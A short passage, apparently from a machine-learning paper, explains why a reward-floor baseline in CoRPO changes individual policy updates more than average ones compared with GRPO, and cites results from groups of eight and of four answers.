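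The floor probably doesn't work by making failures less likely on average. While the group mean stays below the threshold, the baseline is a constant, and milder failures still gain probability because worse ones are penalized more. Even when the baseline switches between the mean and the floor, the average update changes little. In groups of eight, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation counts every difference between two rewards at 7/8 of its size, and CoRPO counts it at between 7/8 and its full size.

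The larger change is in individual updates. Early in training, the floor replaced the group mean as the baseline for about 70 percent of CoRPO's answers, and most of the learning came from penalties. This resembles the high, non-committal baselines that kept policies exploring in bandit problems. It also fits the result of a test with only four answers per prompt, where the group mean is noisier and CoRPO overtook GRPO on the untrained subject within 100 steps.
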